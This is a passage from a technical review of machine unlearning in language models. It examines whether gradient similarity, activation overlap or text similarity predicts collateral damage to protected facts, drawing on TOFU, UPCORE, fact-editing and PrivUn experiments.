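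In the second run, the score on the omitted facts fell further, to 0.382. But the score on the protected facts had also fallen, to 0.412, so the model had mostly become worse at answering this kind of question. Someone who checked only the omitted facts would miss this and might conclude that a broader request had protected the authors' privacy better.

### Why never-learned facts do more damage

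According to Kim and colleagues, the gradient on a never-learned fact has no specific memory to act on, so it overlaps broadly with the protected gradient. This explanation concerns the gradient's direction, but the inner product also depends on the gradient's size, which offers a simpler explanation. At the model's output, the error signal for the correct token has size 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives that token. The signal is 0.005 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.995, and 160 times larger, at 0.8, for an unfamiliar token with a probability of 0.2. Never-learned facts could therefore have the larger inner product even if both groups of gradients pointed in equally harmful directions.

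Other work links low confidence to large gradients. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides forget examples into those near a classifier's decision boundary, which have large gradients, and confidently classified ones, whose gradients are close to zero. Wang and colleagues blame the excessive damage of gradient ascent mainly on the extra weight it gives to tokens the model considers unlikely. When they reduced that weight by multiplying each token's term by a power of its probability, the harm to other data became much smaller relative to the forgetting. They describe this reweighting as a form of early stopping, so the result does not isolate the effect of gradient size.

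Size is a less convincing explanation late in the run. By step 60 the probability of the memorised facts had fallen to about 0.3, so their error signal was roughly 0.7, while that of the never-learned facts could not exceed 1. If the never-learned facts' product with p was still many times larger, direction must have contributed, or the individual gradients within that group must have reinforced each other more. Comparing cosines along the run would help to separate these possibilities, but Kim and colleagues report only the products for this experiment.

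The result may also depend on how closely the never-learned facts resembled the protected ones, since both were short answers about fictitious authors. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent on examples typical of the training data made performance fall rapidly. Atypical examples took more steps to unlearn but gave a better trade-off. The memorised facts had the same style as the never-learned ones, so style alone cannot explain the difference between them. But removing unfamiliar material of a very different kind might do less harm.

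Whatever the cause, this damage is unnecessary when judged against retraining, because retraining without a fact that was never in the training data would leave the model as it was. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) makes a similar point about examples that a model has barely memorised. The original model already behaves on them much as a retrained one would, so unlearning them is unnecessary or trivial. Gradient ascent lowers their probability anyway. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed an extreme case in image classifiers, using altered images optimised to do as much harm as possible. Requests to unlearn these images cut test accuracy to 3.6% on one standard dataset and 0.4% on another.

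### Explaining the run is not forecasting it

Kim and colleagues recomputed the products at every step, so the products help to explain the damage as it occurred. A developer deciding whether to start unlearning would have only the products from the original model, where p was close to zero. The early probabilities also gave little warning. In the second run, the protected probability was still 0.981 at step 12 but had fallen to 0.744 by step 24.

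Even as an explanation, the evidence is about the order of the effects, not their size. Kim and colleagues did not add up the predicted changes and compare the total with the measured rise in loss. They also used raw gradients, which would be a less reliable guide if the software used Adam.

Adding the never-learned facts not only changed the model's familiarity with the forget set but also doubled the number of pairs and halved the weight of each memorised one. In 60 steps of 16 pairs, the first run would have gone through its forget set nearly ten times and the second about five times. The model still forgot the memorised facts just as thoroughly in the second run, probably because the general damage lowered their probability too.

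A third run could have separated these effects by adding the 100 omitted facts instead of the 100 never-learned ones. The forget set would have grown by the same amount, but the model would have known everything in it. Without that run, we can't rule out that some of the extra damage came from the larger and more varied forget set. Neither run has a reported spread across repeated trials, so it is also unclear how much of a small difference, such as 0.609 against 0.640 in ROUGE-L, is chance.

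### Larger forget sets

Kim and colleagues repeated part of the analysis for a model that had learned all the TOFU pairs, using forget sets that they built without access to the training data. The simplest method, free recall, prompted a model to list all it could about an author as questions and answers. A second method followed RWKU, a benchmark about real people, and produced broader questions, for example about an author's writing style. Their own method, CONFS, prompts the target model for information, splits the output into single facts and prompts it with follow-up questions. It then discards answers that the model's output contradicts when the model is prompted again.

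They compared the gradients on the starting model, so this test is closer to a forecast. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last three, calculated from their final results, show the fall in protected probability divided by the fall in forget-set probability, so lower is better.

| Forget set | Share not in the original TOFU pairs | Cosine of that share with p | Measured rise in protected loss | Ratio, gradient ascent | Ratio, NPO | Ratio, ascent with protected descent |
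|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TOFU pairs | 0% | – | – | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 0.84 |

For the three constructed sets, a higher cosine went with a larger rise in protected loss. Because a cosine ignores gradient size, this is some evidence that gradient direction matters. But three sets would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The sets also differed in other ways, including size, with 4,000 pairs in the RWKU-style set and 300 and 392 in the other two.

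The measured rises in loss also do not match the final results of gradient ascent. With CONFS, the protected loss rose by only 0.11, but the average protected probability fell from 0.989 to 0.621, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.47. With free recall, the loss rose by 3.53, but the final probability of 0.527 corresponds to a rise of only about 0.63. The ranking differs too, since the RWKU-style set left the protected facts at a lower probability (0.368) than free recall did, although free recall had the higher cosine and the larger measured rise in loss.

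The results for the original TOFU pairs fit the argument less well. The model had learned all of them, yet gradient ascent on them left the protected probability at 0.331, the lowest of the four. They also produced the most forgetting, but the ratio that adjusts for forgetting is still 0.96, well above the 0.60 for CONFS. NPO shows the same pattern. The ratio rose steadily with the share of facts outside the original pairs only when the method also trained on protected data. Never-learned facts may add to the damage, but leaving them out does not make gradient ascent safe.

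That share only approximates what the model never learned. The matching rule required a single original pair to cover the same fact, and it rejected some facts that the original data clearly contained. For example, one original answer gives an author's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka in Bangladesh, but the rule counted a CONFS question with the answer "Dhaka" as having no match. CONFS also keeps only answers that the model gives fairly consistently, so the model was probably confident about many of the unmatched facts. That confidence could explain their lower cosine, regardless of where the facts came from.

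*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the choice of forget set matters. The researchers tried to stop six language models from reproducing 50 songs or books word for word. They used keyword search to find related text in a large training corpus, then unlearned it with a simplified form of NPO. On average, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21% for the targeted works and 23% for other works. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 29% for the targeted works and 51% for the others. The researchers did not measure gradient conflict, so their results cannot show whether it would have identified the harmful forget sets in advance.

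## A test in which gradient similarity did not predict lost accuracy

In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) ran a test closer to the decision a developer faces. They measured several properties of each forget set on the original model, unlearned the set, and checked which properties correlated with lost accuracy. Gradient similarity did not. The best predictor was the spread of the model's activations within the forget set, a measure that does not use the protected data.

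### One topic at a time

The model was Llama-3.1-8B. The main experiments used Counterfact, a collection of factual prompts such as "Kyoto University is located in the country of". The researchers kept only facts with a one-token answer that the model nearly always completed correctly. A topic model grouped the prompts into seven clusters of around 400 each. The researchers picked one cluster at random as the protected set and used the other six as separate forget sets. They describe the data for the correlations as question-and-answer pairs generated from Wikipedia documents, so that data may come from another collection.

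They unlearned one topic at a time, for the same number of epochs (passes through the forget set). Each run trained only a low-rank adapter on the weights of layer 7's feed-forward block. They chose that layer because, on validation data, editing it had preserved the most general ability for a given amount of forgetting. Every run also trained on the protected cluster to limit the damage.

| Measured before unlearning | Measured after unlearning | Correlation |
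|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients on MMLU and on the forget set | Drop in MMLU accuracy | −0.020 |
| Model's confidence on the forget set | Drop in model utility | −0.021 |
| Hidden-state variance of the forget set | Model utility | −0.714 |

Model utility is a score from the TOFU benchmark. Patil and colleagues describe it as the harmonic mean of the probabilities the model gives to correct answers, adjusted for answer length. Low values dominate a harmonic mean. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18. The last row uses remaining utility rather than the drop in utility, so its negative sign means that forget sets with more variance did more damage.

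The researchers computed the hidden-state variance from the penultimate-layer activations at the last token of each question. The usual variance for such vectors is their average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives outliers a lot of influence. If nine questions lie at a distance of 1 from the mean and a tenth lies at 5, the variance is (9 + 25)/10 = 3.4, and the tenth question contributes almost three quarters of it. The variance takes little compute because it requires no gradients and no protected data, but for the same reason it cannot be used to identify which protected facts are at risk.

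The result for confidence may not contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that facts a model had never learned caused most of the harm. If the correlations used the filtered Counterfact prompts, the model knew nearly all the facts in every topic, so the topics differed too little in familiarity to test that finding.

### How much six or seven points can show

Patil and colleagues do not state how many topics each correlation covers. The clustering suggests seven, or six if they left out the protected cluster, and either would be a very small sample for a correlation.

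A standard way to judge the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. With seven topics the standard error is 0.5. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives approximate 95% intervals:

| Correlation | Interval with seven topics | Interval with six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, −0.020 | −0.76 to 0.74 | −0.82 to 0.80 |
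| Hidden-state variance, −0.714 | −0.95 to 0.08 | −0.97 to 0.23 |

The result for gradient similarity is therefore compatible with a strong positive relationship, a strong negative one or none. With seven points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlation for variance falls just short. If the true correlation between gradient similarity and damage were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it less than one time in five, and it would take about 30 forget sets to detect it four times in five.

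The difference between the two predictors is also uncertain. If both were equally good and the researchers had tested each on a separate set of seven topics, a gap at least as large as the one they found would still appear about 20% of the time. Patil and colleagues also examined at least three properties and built their method on the one that stood out, which adds to the doubt. If three properties were independent of one another and unrelated to damage, at least one would still show a correlation this strong in about 20% of experiments.

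### A probe far from the forgotten facts

The researchers also tested the two predictors on different outcomes, comparing gradient similarity with the drop in MMLU and variance with model utility. Variance might also have failed to predict the drop in MMLU, and gradient similarity might have done better at predicting utility.

MMLU accuracy is hard to predict here because questions on subjects such as law and medicine have little to do with where a university is located. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, at three distances from the forget set. For every combination of model and unlearning method, the average damage shrank with distance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that protected examples whose representations were closer to the forget set lost more of their original answers.

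Patil and colleagues found substantial damage on their other tests. After ten epochs of gradient ascent on whole topics, the average ROUGE (word-overlap) score fell from 0.820 to 0.144 on neighbouring facts and from 1.000 to 0.669 on questions about real authors. MMLU scores may have fallen much less. Ko and colleagues found serious gaps in written answers even when MMLU scores had barely changed. If the drops are small, measurement error makes up more of the differences between topics and weakens the measured correlation. When error accounts for half the variance in the measured drops, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.42.

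Answer format could also have narrowed the range of gradient similarities. MMLU is multiple choice, while Counterfact involves filling in a missing word, and Kim, Jung and colleagues found gradient cosines of about zero between datasets with different kinds of answer. If every topic's similarity with MMLU was close to zero, the differences between topics would be mostly sampling noise and could not predict lost accuracy.

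The researchers had generated 100 neighbouring facts for each topic, in the same format as the forget set, and measured the damage to them. For a fairer test, they could have compared the gradients on those facts with the forget gradient and checked whether their similarity predicted the drop in ROUGE score.

### An update confined to one layer

Gradient similarity may also have failed to predict lost accuracy because it was measured mostly on weights that unlearning did not change. Patil and colleagues do not define their similarity measure or say which weights it covers. If they compared gradients over the whole model, most of the comparison involved layers that unlearning left unchanged. Conflict in those layers cannot cause damage, and including them could hide a strong conflict in layer 7.

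Even the full gradient of layer 7 could give a misleading measure of conflict, because the adapter had very low rank. For gradient ascent the rank was 1, so the compressing matrix A was a single row that reduced each input activation to one number. As in the earlier LoRA example, the conflict at the first step depends on these compressed activations.

Suppose the activations are the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the full weight matrix they produce no conflict, whatever the error signals. If A is (0.6, 0.8), it maps them to 0.6 and 0.8, whose product is 0.48. If A is (0.6, −0.8), the product is −0.48. With identical error signals, the forget step raises the protected loss under the first A and lowers it under the second. A changes during training, but at the start the effect depends on A's random initial values, which a comparison of gradients on the original weights does not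 include.

The number of epochs also matters. If the similarity was a cosine, it did not measure the size of the forget gradient, and unlearning a topic with larger gradients can do more harm in the same number of epochs. Unlearning every topic to the same level of forgetting would have removed part of this difference in harm.

Curvature and noisy gradients could also have hidden a real relationship, since the measurement took place before a run of many steps. The published results cannot separate the effects of curvature, noise, the distant probe and the narrow adapter. Computing the gradients in the adapter's own weights would test the effect of the layer, and repeating the measurement on fresh batches would show how noisy it is. Stopping after a few small steps and checking whether the gradients predicted the damage up to that point would test for curvature. The experiment shows only that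 one way of computing gradient similarity did not predict lost accuracy on one distant test.

### Pruning the outliers

Patil and colleagues tested hidden-state variance further. If a widely spread forget set causes damage, removing its outliers should reduce the damage, so they removed the most unusual 10% of each topic's data and unlearned the rest.

They found the outliers with an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature. It takes few splits to isolate a point far from the others. A point's anomaly score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the point and c is the number expected for a dataset of that size. For 400 points, c is about 11.1, so a point that takes 11.1 splits scores 0.5 and one that takes 5 scores 0.73.

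Removing any 10% of the examples might reduce the damage slightly, so the researchers also removed the same number at random. The table gives the results after ten epochs of gradient ascent, averaged over the Counterfact topics. All columns except the last are ROUGE scores.

| Forget set used | Forget set (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts | Real authors | Real-world facts | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
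| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.433 |
| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.669 | 0.446 | 0.182 |
| Random 10% removed | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.724 | 0.499 | 0.211 |
| Outlying 10% removed | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.706 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

Pruning the outliers preserved far more model utility than random pruning, with almost the same forgetting. It did slightly worse on real authors, and it left neighbouring facts badly damaged.

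The method looks best at the tenth epoch. The researchers also plotted retained ability against forgetting throughout each run and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. For gradient ascent and model utility, the area was 0.343 with the complete set, 0.353 with random pruning and 0.387 with outlier pruning. Outlier pruning's advantage over random pruning was 0.049 for training the model to refuse and 0.062 for NPO, but only 0.011 on trivia questions with longer answers. Across topics, the area's correlation with variance ranged from −0.37 to −0.61, depending on the test of retained ability, and was always weaker than the original −0.714.

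This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the forget set while holding its size fixed. They confirmed that outlier pruning lowered the variance of every topic more than random pruning did, but it may have changed other things too. An outlier could be a question that the topic model put in the wrong cluster, or an oddly worded one with an unusually large gradient, and removing it could help for that reason. Two other ways of finding outliers gave areas of 0.366 and 0.358, closer to random pruning. Without the variances of those pruned sets, it is unclear whether the gains were smaller because variance fell less.

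Variance fell almost linearly as the researchers pruned more of the set, up to half. The trade-off improved most with the first 10%, dipped at 20% and was roughly stable beyond 30%. Patil and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects of heavier pruning, which protects more but also forgets less. That is plausible, but the trade-off is measured as an area that combines forgetting with retention, so it cannot show whether the damage alone kept falling along with variance.

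Facts pruned from the forget set still have to be forgotten, but the model may retain some of them. Under gradient ascent, unlearning the rest of the topic reduced the ROUGE score on the pruned outliers from 1.00 to 0.053. Since the answers were one token long, the model still gave roughly one in twenty of them. The score for randomly pruned facts was 0.022. Someone with a legal right to the deletion of a particular fact might not accept that difference. Still, the large drop in the outliers' score fits the broader finding of *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) that a small part of a forget set can be enough for unlearning.

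### Results from other experiments

In later work, *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) use gradients to choose both forget and protected examples from a mixed collection of text. They pick forget examples whose gradients together approximate the gradient of a few unwanted outputs. For the protected examples, they subtract the part of each gradient that lies along the forget gradient and choose a representative sample of what remains. In most of their tests, this preserved more general ability than an earlier method that ranks examples by gradient cosine alone, with similar forgetting. Gradients evidently help in choosing data, but Bushipaka and colleagues did not test whether gradient similarity predicts which forget set will do more damage, and they did not compare their method with outlier pruning.

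*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) is a more direct counterexample to *UPCORE*'s null result. Grokking occurs when a network that has already fitted its training data begins to generalise well after much more training. The correlation between gradients on the forget and protected data fell from 0.990 to 0.999 before grokking to 0.426 to 0.521 afterwards, and unlearning did less collateral damage. However, the two stages of training differ in much besides their gradients, and the comparison does not show that gradient correlation could rank several forget sets by collateral damage for one finished model.

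A much larger null result comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, separately on 85 new tasks. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on about 140,000 documents from the model's original training data. Across pairs of a task and a document, gradient similarity had a correlation of only 0.061 with forgetting, which accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation. With this many pairs, a small sample cannot explain the weak correlation. Jin and Ren also tested the first-order prediction itself, the inner product of each document's gradient with the actual change in the weights. Its correlation with forgetting was −0.003.

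Gradient similarity may have failed to predict forgetting because it measures how well a particular task matches a particular document, so it could miss effects of the task or the document alone. Some tasks disrupted the model more than others, and some documents were easier to forget whatever the task. A formula that multiplies one number for each task by one number for each document explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. The test's result does not carry over directly to forget sets, because gradients of single documents are noisier than averages over hundreds of examples, and fine-tuning on a new task differs from gradient ascent.

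Jin and Ren had more success making predictions from records of past forgetting. After training a model on a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 documents, then used the pattern from earlier tasks to estimate it for the rest. In one test of predicting which examples the model would start to get wrong, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 58 out of 100, compared with 6 for random guessing. The method needs measurements from a fine-tuned model, so a developer would have to begin the training before getting the forecast.

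## Gradient similarity as a predictor in fact editing and multi-task training

Researchers have tested gradient similarity as a predictor in two fields close to unlearning. In fact editing, a developer changes one answer in a trained model and wants to know which other answers will change with it. In multi-task training, one network learns several tasks at once and does worse on some of them than if it had learned them alone. In both fields, gradient similarity looks like a weaker predictor of collateral damage than the best-known correlation suggests, but a recent experiment on personal data gives it more support.

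### Where an edited fact spreads

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it gives Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship as Syrian. A consistent model should then also change related answers, such as the language he speaks. These further changes are called ripple effects. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called GradSim to indicate where they occur. GradSim is the cosine between the gradient of the probability of the original answer and the gradient of the probability of the answer to a related question. Using the standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, reverses the direction of both gradients, so the cosine between them stays the same.

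They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, two methods that rewrite weights in the layers where a model appears to store facts. The related questions came from the RippleEdits benchmark. To score the edited models, they sampled 50 answers per question and counted how many contained the correct new answer. They also measured how much the log-probability of that answer rose, both on its own and relative to the rise for the edited fact. GradSim correlated positively with all three scores, with a highest correlation of 0.85.

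That figure may overstate how finely GradSim ranks questions. The data formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two equal-sized clusters with centres four standard deviations apart on both axes produce a correlation of 0.8 even with no relationship within either. GradSim could therefore separate the two groups well but predict poorly within each.

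The researchers also examined three kinds of failure. A model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria still answered "Syria" when asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", and the gradients for the edited fact and its negation were very similar. The model also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits in one language carried over poorly to the other, and GradSim was mostly near zero.

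The abstract links these failures to low GradSim, but in the negation and language examples the wrong answer had the high similarity. The three cases fit a simpler rule, that a new answer spreads to questions with similar gradients whether or not it is correct for them. If forgetting spreads the same way, it could affect protected facts whose gradients are similar to those of the forgotten data.

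### Facts that an edit should leave alone

RippleEdits also has two tasks of facts that should stay the same after the edit, much like a protected set. On these tasks, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability. They take this as confirming that GradSim is specific to knowledge that ought to change, but for predicting side effects it is a null result. One possible reason is that GradSim uses the gradient for the old answer, while the edit moves the weights to favour the new one, which may be a different direction.

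Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared GradSim with CLaRE, their measure of activation overlap. CLaRE is the cosine similarity between the model's activations for two facts, taken at the last word-piece of the subject in the deepest of the layers thought to store facts. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs of one edited and one unedited fact and applied five editing methods. The table gives the range of Spearman rank correlations across the five methods.

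| Model and measured change, from Baser and colleagues | GradSim | Activation cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answer log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT2-XL, all output scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J, answer log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J, all output scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama3-8B, answer log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama3-8B, all output scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

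Activations did better in every case, but the correlations should be read with some caution. Both measures of change ignore its sign, so an answer that became more likely counts as much as one that became less likely. The researchers also chose the pairs to cover a wide range of observed changes, which tends to give higher correlations than a random sample would. Their separate comparison of layers gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama3 at the same layer, although it is meant to use the same pairs. Those correlations are still well above GradSim's result for the model.

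High activation overlap does not guarantee a large change either. In GPT2-XL, activations for the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a cosine similarity of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues also list a change of 2.12 as minimal, though this is about an eightfold change in probability if the logarithm is natural.

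GradSim may have been at a disadvantage because it was computed over the whole model, while the editing methods change only a few layers. The same mismatch may have affected the null result in *UPCORE*. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* by computing gradients only for the weights in the edited layer. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J and divided the edits into thirds by each property they had measured beforehand.

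For most methods, higher gradient similarity was still associated with more of the wanted changes, but its association with damage to preserved facts was weaker. Damage rose more clearly with the similarity between the edited fact's activation and those of the preserved facts, and most clearly with how tightly the preserved facts' activations clustered. This is compatible with Patil and colleagues' finding of more damage when the *forget* set was widely spread, because the clustering here is among preserved facts. Huang and colleagues describe their results as correlational, since they did not vary any of these properties experimentally.

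### Why activations suit edits

The way these editors work helps explain the advantage of activations. Within the edited layer, a weight matrix W multiplies an input activation k, which editing papers call a key. An editor looks for a change D to W that shifts the output for the edited fact by a chosen amount r. The smallest change that does this is D = rkᵀ/(k·k). For another fact with key k′, the same change shifts the output by

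Dk′ = r(k·k′)/(k·k).

If both keys have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the other fact's output shifts by 80% as much as the edited fact's. Editing methods used in practice add terms to protect other knowledge, but similar keys still make it harder to change one output without changing the other.

The shift can help or harm the other fact, depending on that fact's error signal e′, because the first-order change in its loss is 0.8(e′·r). Baser and colleagues measured only the size of the change, so they did not need to predict its sign. For a well-memorised fact, e′ is close to zero, but a large shift in almost any direction can still make the answer wrong because of the loss's curvature. This may be why activation similarity also tracked the damage that Huang and colleagues measured.

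Gradient ascent differs from fact editing because each step also depends on the forget example's error signal and the process has no natural end. An edit is complete once the layer produces the chosen output, and the loss on the new answer cannot fall below zero, whereas the forget loss has no upper limit. A measurement on the original weights should therefore stay relevant longer for a small edit than for a long unlearning run.

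Even a small edit can damage many closely related facts. Huang and colleagues found that, on average, an edit made the model wrong on 65% of the preserved facts, which they had chosen because they were close to the edited one. The rate was highest, at 71%, for AlphaEdit, which restricts the weight change so that it has no effect on a stored set of other keys. This restriction evidently did not protect many facts outside the set. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also found severe effects on 16.5% of unrelated facts, even with a leading editing method.

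### Tasks that share a network

Multi-task training tests the relationship over whole training runs. The tasks usually share a network, and each has its own small output layer. Because training is meant to lower every task's loss, conflict here means the tasks' gradients point in opposing directions. Many researchers have blamed this conflict when joint training makes a task worse, and have developed methods such as PCGrad to reduce it.

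In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) separated how well a network fits its training examples from how well it handles new ones, which this explanation tends to combine. In one experiment, they split a set of clothing images into two halves and used the first as the target task. Training on both halves together gave better test accuracy than training on the first alone, but randomly shuffling the second half's labels made test accuracy worse than training alone. These differences appeared early in training, when the runs were compared at the same target-task training loss and that loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, so failure to minimise it could not explain them.

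They then tested whether the amount of conflict predicted either outcome. They took three target tasks from CIFAR-100, an image dataset split into 20 classification tasks, and trained each alongside randomly chosen sets of other tasks. At each epoch, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks, averaged over 200 batches.

Lower gradient similarity was associated with several signs of poorer optimisation, including a sharper loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the training loss more, but similarity had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For fish classification, the set of companion tasks with the *lowest* gradient similarity gave the highest test accuracy.

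The measure depends on the number of tasks as well as on conflict, because the combined gradient includes the target task's own gradient. If all the tasks had perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine would be 1/√K for K tasks, falling from 0.71 with two tasks to 0.22 with 20 even though no two tasks conflicted. Mueller and colleagues varied the number of tasks between 2 and 20, so low similarity may partly reflect training on more tasks and more data. That could hide a relationship between conflict and test accuracy, and could also explain some of the apparent effect of conflict on optimisation.

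Two tasks can harm each other even when their gradients don't conflict on average. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of metals. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The paper describes this as slight conflict, consistent with the harm to hardness predictions, but the average is indistinguishable from zero. The amount of resistivity data was more informative. Increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 examples raised the share of variation in hardness that the model explained, but increasing it further to 25,000 lowered that share from 0.87 to 0.76.

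Large language models may show little gradient conflict during ordinary training. *PiKE* (2025) reports that their task gradients are usually aligned or close to perpendicular. Alignment helps joint training because a step that lowers one task's loss often lowers another's too, but in unlearning it amounts to conflict.

The finding about test accuracy applies only partly to unlearning. Whether a model will keep the particular facts used as probes is closer to how well a network fits its training data. Test accuracy is a better comparison for questions outside the probes. Multi-task studies also usually compare networks trained in different ways, whereas developers doing unlearning start with one trained model and want to know how much its existing abilities will decline.

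### Personal records outside the deletion request

In *PrivUn*, the closest of these tests to unlearning, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a developer has found only some of the private records that a model should forget. They took names and personal details from the Enron corpus, a public collection of about 500,000 company emails, and wrote every record as the same kind of question, asking for one detail about one person. They trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on these records and on news articles, then unlearned a listed portion of the records and tested both the listed and unlisted ones.

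Forgetting spread almost completely from the listed records to the unlisted ones. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct detail for 14.5% of the records. After gradient ascent on a listed 20%, it did so for 0.49% of the listed records and 0.43% of the unlisted ones. Its scores on questions about the news and on MMLU barely changed. The shared question format may explain much of this pattern, since unlearning could have suppressed the model's response to that kind of question instead of removing individual records. Fine-tuning on only 50 records restored the correct answer for about 54% of the listed records and 55% of the unlisted ones.

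To find out which unlisted records lost the most, the researchers measured each record's drop in log-probability. They compared these drops with three measures of association between the unlisted and listed records:

- **Gradients:** the dot product between the unlisted record's gradient and the average gradient of the listed records, using only the tokens of the personal detail.
- **Activations:** the average cosine between the unlisted record's activations and those of the listed records, layer by layer.
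- **Social links:** a PageRank score, which reflects how well connected a person is in the network of who emailed whom.

Under gradient ascent, the gradient measure had a correlation of 0.73 with forgetting, which accounts for just over half of the variation. Under NPO, the correlation was 0.55, or about 31% of the variation. This drop is unsurprising because NPO reweights the examples after its first step. Activation similarity had no meaningful correlation with forgetting at the input layer and reached at most 0.36, at the last hidden layer. The social network did not predict forgetting (correlation −0.05). After unlearning, one well-connected contact's details became about 40 times more likely.

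This is good evidence that gradients can identify which records outside a forget set will lose probability. The spread was welcome here because the unlisted records were also meant to disappear, but the same calculation applies to facts a developer wants to protect. The researchers' definition of the gradient measure doesn't include when in the run they computed it, so it is unclear whether 0.73 counts as a forecast.

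The gradient and activation results are not directly comparable, because the researchers deliberately used a dot product for gradients but a cosine for activations, so only the gradient measure depends on vector length. Part of the 0.73 may therefore reflect how well the model knew each record, regardless of its link to the listed ones. Gradient cosines for the same records would help separate these explanations. A real advantage for gradients is still plausible, since gradient ascent builds its weight change from gradients, whereas fact editors solve for a chosen output.

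Chen, Wang and colleagues also used the measure to choose which records to unlearn. They ranked the records by the dot product of each one's gradient with the average gradient of the full set, and applied gradient ascent to the top 10%. Fine-tuning then recovered 32% of the private details, about the same as after unlearning a random half of the records. The ranking was therefore useful, although the dot product also favours records with large gradients. Choosing a forget set to spread forgetting widely could also make the model forget protected data.

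## Forecasting damage from text similarity alone

Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights and a lot of computing power. A developer could instead compare the texts themselves, assuming that unlearning does the most harm to material that resembles the forget set. Su, Shah and Le tested this in *PreUnlearn*, published in June 2026. Their predictor uses no gradients or activations from the target model, but it forecast much of the variation in damage, even for topics outside its training data. A gradient signal would have to forecast damage better than this predictor to justify the extra computation and access it requires.

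### A hundred forget sets from Wikipedia

The texts came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Su, Shah and Le converted each passage into 384 numbers (an embedding) with a sentence encoder, a small network that gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. They then grouped the passages into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from these topics, along with separate passages for evaluation. The median topic had only 346 passages, too few to fill ten forget sets without repeats, so the study is closer to ten independent cases than to a hundred.

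They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. Every run used the same learning rate and lasted about 60 steps.

UNDIAL trains the model towards a fixed target instead of raising a loss without limit. The method, described in *UNDIAL* (2024), starts with the original model's scores for each possible next token. It subtracts a constant γ from the score of the token to be forgotten, converts the scores into probabilities, and trains the model to reproduce them. Subtracting γ multiplies the token's odds by e^(−γ). With γ = 3, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a target of 0.31, and the training signal for that token disappears once the model reaches the target. The paper argues that this fixed target makes UNDIAL less prone to collapse than gradient ascent.

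At the first step, UNDIAL is a reweighted form of gradient ascent. If the original model gives a token the probability π, the algebra shows that UNDIAL multiplies that token's ascent gradient by

π(1 − e^(−γ)) / (1 − π + πe^(−γ)).

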